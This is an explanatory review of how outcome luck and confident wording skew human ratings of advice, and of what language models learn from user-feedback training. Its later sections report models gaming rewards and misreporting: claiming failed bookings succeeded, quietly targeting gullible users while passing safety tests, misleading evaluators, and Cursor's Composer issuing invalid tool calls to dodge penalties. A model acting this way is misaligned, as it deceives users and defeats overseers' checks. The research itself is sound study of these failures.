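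Other remedies direct the rater's attention to the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Sezer and colleagues in which outcome bias fell when people considered the decision-maker's intentions before rating. Experience may also help. In a separate study of 181 doctors and medical students, senior staff showed less outcome bias than junior staff. They may have learned to discount luck, or they may have been more confident in their first opinion and slower to revise it.

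In some versions of the lottery experiments, clients could see which lottery the adviser had chosen. When ratings had no effect on pay, advisers followed their clients' preferences 75.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% when nobody rated them. Clients rated advisers 1.15 points higher for following their preferences, but 1.72 points higher for an above-average payout.

When ratings determined the advisers' pay, the rating bonus for following the client's preference shrank to 0.38 points, while the bonus for a high payout stayed about the same, at 1.78. The researchers ran the unpaid version online and the paid version in a laboratory, so pay may not explain the whole difference. When clients could compare their payouts with those of other clients, the bonus for a high payout grew to 2.64 points, and advisers followed their clients' preferences only 56.5% of the time, down from 76.1%. The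 comparison seems to have affected advisers partly through the ratings, since they followed preferences more often after clients had rewarded them for doing so. Ratings can therefore improve advisers' behaviour, but less so when the ratings mostly reflect luck.

The principals in Tilburg also had a financial reason to be fair. They kept the same agent for all five rounds and could have used their payments to encourage the investments they wanted, but they still rewarded luck. Only having principals pay before the draw removed its influence completely. A developer can similarly collect ratings before the result is known, although users may then reward advice for sounding confident.

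### What reward learning assumes about raters

Developers who train a model on people's preferences have to assume something about what those people are comparing. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't specify what its scores measure. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two possibilities. Under the *return* model, which earlier work had commonly assumed, people tend to prefer the behaviour that collected more reward. Under the *regret* model, they tend to prefer the behaviour that came closer to the best available decisions. For a single decision,

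regret = V − Q

where V is the expected result of the best available choice and Q is the expected result of the choice the agent made. Both are averages over everything that could have happened, so regret ignores luck.

Suppose two agents in the Tilburg investments each invest 50 of their principal's 100 points. One wins, leaving the principal with 225 points, while the other loses and leaves 50. A rater who follows the return model strongly prefers the agent who won. If the rater wants the highest average, the best choice is to invest all 100 points, which yields 116.7 on average, compared with 108.3 for investing 50. Both agents therefore have a regret of 8.3 points, and a rater who follows the regret model has no preference between them.

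Return-based preferences can favour caution. If one agent invests everything and another invests nothing, the cautious agent's principal ends up richer two times out of three. Suppose raters always prefer the agent with the richer principal, and a developer fits one Bradley–Terry score to each strategy. The cautious strategy will score 0.69 points higher, even though the bold one earns 16.7% more on average, because the labels record which principal ended up richer but not by how much. The payments in Tilburg favoured risk instead, since principals paid extra for big wins and didn't deduct anything for big losses. Luck can therefore make a model too cautious or too bold, depending on whether users pick the agent that did better or show how pleased they are.

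Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the return model in their own data, and that training based on it produced behaviour closer to what people wanted. The regret model may do less well where luck strongly affects results and raters know the result. The Tilburg principals had all the information they needed to calculate regret, but they rewarded returns. A developer who applied the regret model to the principals' payments would conclude that the lucky agents had made better decisions.

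## Before the result is known, does confident advice get better ratings?

When users rate advice before the result is known, luck can't affect their ratings. But they can judge only what they see in the answer, including how sure it sounds. If people prefer advice that sounds certain, a model can earn better ratings by overstating its confidence, without giving better advice.

### The payoff from a flat prediction

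Suppose an adviser is 60% sure that a share will rise. The adviser can make a flat prediction ("it will rise") or hedge ("it will probably rise, but it could easily fall"). If the client's approval of a flat prediction is worth +1 when it comes true and −c when it doesn't, the average payoff is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × c = 0.6 − 0.4c

A hedge is never completely right or wrong, so we can assume it scores 0.2 whatever the result. If c is 2, the flat prediction averages −0.2, so the adviser should hedge. If c is 0.5, the flat prediction averages 0.4, twice as much as the hedge. The two average the same when c is 1.

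More generally, if a hedge earns h, a flat prediction pays better whenever the adviser's confidence p satisfies

p > (h + c) / (1 + c)

When c is 2, confident advice beats hedging only if the adviser is more than 73% sure. When c is 0.5, the threshold falls to 47%. An adviser who picks the likelier of two directions is always at least 50% sure, so at that value hedging would never be the better choice.

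Luck lowers c by giving clients a reason to forgive mistakes. If someone claims to know the capital of Palau and gets it wrong, they were probably bluffing. A share that falls after a "buy" recommendation is much weaker evidence of a bluff, since a good tip like the chipmaker one loses money almost as often as a worthless one. If clients excuse three misses out of four, the average penalty drops from 2 to 0.5, which is low enough for sounding certain to improve ratings. Some clients will still punish unlucky advice because of outcome bias, but not in ratings they give before the result.

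### A preference for overconfident advisers

In all three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to a reasonably well-calibrated one. Both advisers were fictional and estimated the chance that each of several shares would rise, but the overconfident one gave more extreme estimates. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early press release on the research, the advisers assessed 24 shares and got the direction right equally often, yet two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

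The students thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls. Price and Stone call this a *confidence heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. It is reasonable when people who know more also sound surer, but it fails when advisers can choose how sure to sound.

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), participants acted as advisers and tried to sell their advice. In one experiment they competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a single customer. The advisers were overconfident in both experiments, which helped them sell, but competition strengthened this incentive and made them more overconfident.

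*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report reproduced on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, describes an experiment by Moore in which buyers had to guess people's weights. Before buying advice, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's answer. More confident advisers attracted more buyers, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers over the game. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this. Advisers' answers did not become increasingly precise when buyers could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser. Training a language model creates a similar contest when developers reward an answer for scoring better than other answers to the same prompt.

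### When clients can check the advice

Confidence can backfire if clients find out that the adviser was wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read invented cases of eyewitness testimony and found that a mistake did much more damage to a confident witness's credibility than to a hesitant one's.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether access to feedback could explain why this result differed from Price and Stone's. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant received estimates from one fictional adviser, who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, another never learned, and a third could pay to find out.

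| Average credibility rating | Right, with feedback | Wrong, with feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | 4.41 | 2.39 | 3.54 |
| Hesitant adviser | 4.27 | 2.98 | 3.20 |

Without feedback, participants gave confident advisers higher ratings whether the advice was right or wrong. They also moved their own estimates an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's, compared with 60% for a hesitant one. With feedback, confidence raised the rating of a correct adviser by only 0.14 points, which could have been chance, and lowered the rating of an incorrect one by 0.59 points.

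If ratings changed in proportion to how often the adviser was right, these figures roughly imply that sounding confident would raise the average rating only for advisers who were right more than 81% of the time. In an earlier experiment with 184 people, Sah and colleagues found that confidence raised ratings by 0.33 points when the adviser was right and lowered them by 0.61 when the adviser was wrong, which would put the threshold at 65%. By either estimate, an adviser who is 60% sure would get better ratings by admitting it when clients will see clear feedback. When clients won't see clear feedback, confidence adds 0.34 points even if the adviser is always wrong.

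When feedback cost one ticket in a draw for a $100 prize, participants bought it only about 22% of the time. Among those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Participants who bought none moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 42% towards a hesitant adviser's. Among those who bought some, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Since participants chose whether to buy, buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways.

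Investors have even more trouble judging advice. Share prices are public, but a client may need decades of returns to tell a good adviser from a lucky one. An overconfident investment adviser is therefore much less likely to lose credibility than someone who confidently misjudges a stranger's weight five times in a row.

Users can learn how far to trust an AI system's expressions of confidence if they get quick, clear feedback. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked people 50 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, participants could rely on a fictional AI agent's answer or choose to look up the capital later, and they immediately learned whether they had chosen well. When the agent sounded sure only if it was right, participants made the better choice 97% of the time.

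Another group saw Marvin give five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and relied on those answers 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 questions, Marvin's confidence matched its accuracy, but this group still made the better choice only 86% of the time. A third group, who had seen five hesitant right answers instead, reached 98%. False confidence therefore harmed later choices more than false modesty did, even with immediate feedback. Five wrong predictions about share prices would have given users far less reason to distrust Marvin.

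### First impressions

Clients who can't check advice may judge it by their first impression of the adviser. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014) showed 1,274 people videos of actors playing two financial advisers. On each of four topics, such as paying off debt, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect. When participants couldn't tell which was better, they relied on signs such as a professional credential displayed beside the adviser's name. The paper also cites a field study by Australia's financial regulator, in which more than 80% of consumers trusted the adviser they had met, although only 5% had received good advice by objective standards.

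*Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) models how a client's trust in an adviser can grow without evidence. Suppose a client thinks an adviser has a 60% chance of being good, and that good advisers give correct advice 75% of the time while bad ones give it 25% of the time. One clearly correct recommendation should raise the 60% to 82%. A recommendation the client can't evaluate should leave it unchanged. But if the client counts each unclear recommendation from a favoured adviser as correct, four of them will raise the 60% to 99%. Almost two-thirds of the study's participants made choices consistent with this bias.

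Agnew and colleagues didn't test how confident the advisers sounded, but a confident first answer could plausibly have a similar effect on a chatbot user. The user's later ratings would then partly reflect that first impression, so they wouldn't be fully independent evidence about each answer.

### "Not sure" versus "60%"

People may dislike advisers who sound unsure of themselves without disliking advice that describes uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't penalise advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or said that one event was "more likely" than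 another.

Chicago Booth's research summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. When choosing between two advisers, most preferred the one who included uncertainty. But they didn't like it when a confident-sounding adviser qualified a prediction with "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later added confidence intervals (ranges likely to contain the true value) to advisers' estimates. In all but one study, people followed this advice at least as much as advice without intervals.

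These results are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, because both of their advisers stated probabilities and students preferred the more extreme ones. The difference is possibly due to the comparison people were making. A client who hears 60% from one adviser and 90% from another may assume that the second knows more, but if the second makes a flat prediction instead, the client may find it unrealistic. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) asked whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive explains the difference. For example, they might forgive an adviser for not foreseeing a random event, but not for failing to look up a fact.

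The audience may also matter. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas including financial advice and sports. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. Price and Stone, by contrast, found that students who enjoyed effortful thinking more strongly preferred the overconfident adviser. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because enjoying thought isn't the same as reflecting before answering, but they make it hard to predict which users will reward a careful answer.

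How much honesty lowers a rating may therefore depend on the wording. The chipmaker tip has about a 53% chance of making money. Wording it as "I'm not sure, but maybe buy" would probably lower its rating, while "there's a 53% chance of a gain" might not. But a probability so close to 50% may still disappoint users who wanted a recommendation, especially if another answer confidently predicts an 8% rise.

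### Reward models that penalised hedging

Reward models can learn from human judgements to score hedged answers lower. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, with 183 questions about capital cities. They followed each question with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", so that the scores would depend on how confident the wording was. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's") averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

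The model therefore scored plain statements highest, with a large penalty for hedging and a smaller one for emphasis. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average scores imply that a plain opening should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time and an emphatic one 96% of the time.

A model can overstate its confidence just by leaving out its doubts, because people hear plain statements as confident. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people similar answer openings and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, but chose to look it up about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

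The human judgements used to train the reward model were much less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues examined the training datasets, in which annotators had chosen between pairs of answers. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so annotators chose answers containing a hedge about 47% of the time. Emphatic expressions appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight human preference, but the test also gave it only the opening words of an answer. Tone might have mattered less if it had scored complete answers.

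Reward models show a similar bias when answers include numerical confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added random confidence scores from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their scores, one with 7–10 and the other with 0–3, the models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the test classed that answer as the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer a low one, the models became much more likely to pick the worse answer.

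Since both copies carried a confidence score, this comparison can't show whether the models rewarded high confidence or penalized low confidence. It is compatible with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that hedging was the main problem. Leng and colleagues also developed ways to correct the bias, by training the reward model to reward high confidence only on better answers or by adjusting its scores during training.

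Both tests used small, openly available reward models from 2024 or earlier, so they show how this bias can arise but not how strong it is in systems developed in 2026. However, the thumbs-up predictor for Meta's character chatbots undervalued clarifying questions, which is a related fault.

### An extroverted financial adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether users could recognise good investment advice from a chatbot. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious saver who wanted regular dividends. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, first asked about their preferences and then discussed four shares with them, one at a time. Participants ranked the shares by how much they wanted to invest in each and rated the adviser on seven questions, each on a scale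 from 1 to 7.

A financial expert had already scored each share by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and averages 0 for random ones. This measure didn't depend on the shares' later returns, so market luck couldn't affect it.

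Thirty-one participants each tried two versions of the adviser, one instructed to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more anxious. Participants' rankings matched the expert's less closely, on average, after they talked to the extroverted adviser (a correlation of 0.122) than after they talked to the conscientious one (0.26). But participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 compared with 4.89). If they had no preference, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 times (p = 0.005).

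The other ratings were less clear. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.58 for the extroverted adviser and 5.27 for the conscientious one. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.179), although the paper's abstract says that users were more satisfied with the extroverted adviser. The abstract also reports greater emotional trust, but that difference was significant only among participants whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (p = 0.034). It wouldn't survive a standard correction for asking seven questions, whereas the difference in willingness to use the adviser would.

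The evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse guidance is also weak. Takayanagi and colleagues don't report that the gap between 0.122 and 0.26 is significant, and with only four shares to rank, individual correlations are very noisy. Random rankings of four items have correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the gap between two averages of 31 people has a standard error of roughly 0.15, about the size of the gap itself.

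The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. The extroverted adviser also used more positive words and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Users may have preferred the extroverted adviser because it was friendlier, more optimistic or more confident.

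A second part of the study provides better evidence that users had trouble recognising good advice. Another 29 participants compared an adviser that used their stated preferences with one that didn't. When the personalised adviser had captured more than half of the preferences correctly, participants' rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.481, significantly better than the 0.110 they achieved with the other adviser. But none of the seven ratings differed significantly between the two advisers at the 5% level, so they would have given a developer little reason to choose the personalised one.

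### Same recommendation, different style

A larger experiment, reported in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), varied the style of financial advice while keeping the facts, main reasoning and recommendation the same. It covered eight decisions, including whether to buy travel insurance and how to pay off debt. Each decision had three versions of the advice, one in the neutral style of an AI assistant, one in the measured style of a professional planner and one in the chatty style of an online forum. Each of 285 US adults read advice on four of the decisions and rated it on ten questions.

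Participants gave the professional style better ratings than the AI style on nine of the ten questions. The differences ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations and were largest for readability. Participants also rated the overall quality of advice in the AI style 0.47 standard deviations higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label. In a separate side-by-side comparison, 47.4% of participants ranked the professional version first, 29.1% the forum version and 23.5% the AI version.

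Participants preferred the professional version to the AI style, but saw no significant difference in how well the two acknowledged risk. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), an analysis of the same experiment, found that people who thought the advice acknowledged risks well also rated its overall quality slightly higher. After accounting for quality and other impressions, it found no separate link between acknowledging risk and trust. About half the participants also said they had considered risks and uncertainties when choosing their favourite version. These associations and self-reports don't prove that adding a warning would raise ratings, but they give no sign that users generally rate advice lower for including one.

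The experiment does show that style can raise ratings when the recommendation stays the same. The professional style was rated 0.27 standard deviations higher than the AI style on overall quality. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the professional version would be higher than one of the AI version about 58% of the time. By comparison, an investment adviser whose results are better by a tenth of a standard deviation has the higher return in only about 53% of head-to-head comparisons. A developer who switched from returns to immediate ratings would get a more consistent signal, but that signal would partly measure the writing.

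## What do models learn when they are trained on user satisfaction?

People give higher ratings to advice that turns out well by luck, and sometimes to advice that is worded confidently. Reward models can exaggerate these preferences. How much this changes a model's advice depends on how much weight ratings get in training and on which other rewards counteract them. In the best-known failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

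### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

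Changes to a training signal that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a careful answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the careful answer earns 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w. The careful answer earns more as long as w is below one-third. Starting from zero, two changes that each add 0.2 to w would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise w to 0.4, and the flattering answer would earn more.

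OpenAI attributes the failure only partly to ratings. It considers thumbs-up data useful in general, but says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account doesn't establish how much of the failure was due to ratings.

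OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. But the live test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even if live tests look good.

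Training on preferences isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training to see whether they abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions or protected users' self-image. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

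These results suggest that much of a model's sycophancy may come from the text and example answers it learned from. They don't explain why GPT-4o became more sycophantic from one version to the next, and Yang and colleagues didn't test training on live user ratings.

### Four settings with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the main controlled experiment that isolates the effect of ratings. The experiment mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. Other language models played the users and rated the model's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second,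 then repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the user and offer practical help |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user's good experience after taking it | Leave out the drawbacks |
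| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had been safety-trained and rarely caused problems, except sometimes in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training on user feedback, it began to behave harmfully, and its behaviour grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and suggested how to avoid getting caught. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

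In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model could read a short description of each user, and those 2% had traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group while treating everyone else appropriately. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

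The model could tell users apart even without an explicit description of their character. In another version, half the users rewarded bad behaviour and the only clue was their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red but not those who liked blue. When there was no clue at the start, it used the conversation, though less accurately. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and 20% of conversations with those who didn't. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might learn which users reward bold share tips, perhaps because the last few tips they received had paid off.

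The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into each round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, screening stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler manipulation. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour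 from the borderline ones that remained.

### When a harmful step turns out well

The setting where users asked for advice on a risky step comes closest to a lucky result. One user, stressed at work, asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax. Other cases involved smoking, overspending and neglecting medication. A second language model read the chatbot's answer and estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determined whether they did. The conversation then continued, and users who had taken the harmful step had a good experience, which could lead them to rate later answers more highly.

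The reward was the average rating over the conversation, so the original advice got credit for the user's later good mood. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and a much larger share of users took the harmful step.

As with a lucky share tip, the adviser earned a better rating from a result that didn't show the advice was good. But the researchers had arranged for the harmful step to go well, so luck played no part in the result. Williams and colleagues call this arrangement unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge. They also argue that a model might learn to encourage only users who are likely to have a good experience in the short term.

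With real gambling, some users would win and others would lose. If users who win, lose or decline the gamble give average ratings of R_win, R_loss and R_decline, and the chance of winning is p, encouraging the gamble earns a better average rating when

p × R_win + (1 − p) × R_loss > R_decline

Suppose users who bet and win rate later answers 9 out of 10, those who bet and lose give 5, and those who decline to bet give 6. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the Tilburg experiments, where a win raised people's opinion of a decision by more than a loss lowered it. Encouraging users to bet would then raise the average rating whenever the chance of winning was above 25%. If users had a 30% chance of doubling their stake, they would lose 40% of it on average, yet the average rating would rise from 6 to 6.2. If half the losers left without giving a rating, the average would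 be about 6.8. But if losers gave a 3, encouraging users to bet would raise the average only if the chance of winning was above 50%.

If every user left a rating and results were independent, the gain of 0.2 points would reach 1.96 standard errors after about 320 conversations, so luck wouldn't obscure this incentive for long.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they cited a study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that similar effects occur with people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model or other stand-in for human judgement scores the answers. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

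Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a story or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved more answers after training, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, though correctness barely improved. They also became worse at spotting errors:

| Share of wrong answers that evaluators approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
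| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model presented invented or selective evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the quick checks evaluators tended to make. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

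Other researchers later checked the code and reported that it cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. When the critics reran the original training with the general reward model, the resulting model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

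The critics then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Correctness now rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again, correctness was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result must therefore also have depended on the older model or the lack of reasoning. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

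Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulated evaluators who lack the time to check a long text. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the flaws probably made the effect look much larger. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model can usually read the text it is asked about.

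The flawed set-up does resemble a high-variance domain in that neither the model nor the user may be able to recognise the right answer. A model can't know whether a share will rise in the next two weeks, and neither can a user who rates the advice immediately. Training can still reward the more persuasive argument in that case. But unlike the story model, an investment adviser can give a probability instead of having to choose one answer and defend it.

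### Training on live users at Meta and Cursor

Meta and Cursor have published more detail than OpenAI about the signals they use. The experiment by Han and colleagues raised heart reactions to Meta's chatbot by 28%, but only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The model's helpfulness score, from a separate reward model, fell by 16%. Giving hearts a third as much weight raised them by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%.

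Hearts, like thumbs-ups, often came at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training with the larger weight increased the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in every reply, even though the user kept writing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Han and colleagues' reward model predicted hearts accurately, with scores that had a 0.95 correlation with the rate of hearts in live tests across ten versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. A developer could therefore have an excellent measure of satisfaction that gave almost no information about whether financial advice was correct.

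Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's character chatbots, found two more biases in models that predict users' reactions. Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, so a predictor can score well by recognising the topic instead of judging the answer. Predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. In investing, this second bias could allow luck to affect the predictions even when no one asks about results. A user who begins by mentioning a profit is already in a good mood, and the predictor may credit the next answer for that mood.

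A reward can rise while the product gets worse, as happened with the twelfth version of the character chatbots. A reward model trained on user conversations gave its answers a 70.7% preference rate over the previous version's, while one trained on internal test conversations gave them only 43.7%. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the preference rate below 65%. It uses predictions of users' reactions only to help choose example answers for training.

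Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model behind it on the suggestions users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company extended this approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. In a live test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

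Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to change a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a penalty by issuing an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other flaw led Composer to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions.

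Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, and that each attempt helps the developers find a flaw in the reward. This is plausible for programming, where users can see whether the code works and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Even so, they describe the signal as noisy and need large batches of data to make progress. With investment advice, a few good months in the market could make a flaw look like an improvement.

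### Luck on its own

None of these studies varies luck while keeping the quality of advice the same. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Williams and colleagues made the harmful step turn out well. The answers in Wen and colleagues' study were right or wrong regardless of chance. Meta and Cursor recorded users' reactions without separating the quality of the work from luck. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains models on chance outcomes, but without user ratings.

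The closest test, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), concerns what AI agents write down for later use. It simulated 256 tasks, each with two tools, one of which had a much better record. In a scripted first attempt, an agent used one of the tools, and the experiment assigned a success or a chance failure. A language model then wrote a lesson from the attempt. In a new session, the same model read the lesson, the result and both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next attempt.

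Eleven models chose between two tools after the better one had failed by chance. On average, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they had read the lesson from that failure, and 0.4% of the time when they had read an irrelevant note instead. The failure and the records were the same in both cases. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points when the records didn't specify whether failures were independent, and about 4 points when the records included an explicit statement that they were. Six models clearly showed the effect. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was smaller than 10 points.

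A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no comparable effect. The models' errors were therefore the opposite of people's reactions in Tilburg. One possible reason is that the standard instruction for writing lessons called for recovery procedures after a failure. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction after successes and failures, and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, the 11.6% fell to 3.1%. With the standard instruction plus a reminder to judge the decision by what was known at the time, it fell only to 7.5%.

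These lessons changed what the models read, not their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and no users rated anything. To test training on ratings, researchers could have a model advise people on gambles with known odds, like those in Tilburg. Each person would rate the advice before the draw and again afterwards. The researchers would train one copy of the model on the early ratings and another on the late ones. If the copy trained on late ratings consistently recommended riskier gambles than the other, the cause would be people's reactions to the results, because both copies would have learned from the same advice.

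## When does luck average out in training, and when does it bias the model?

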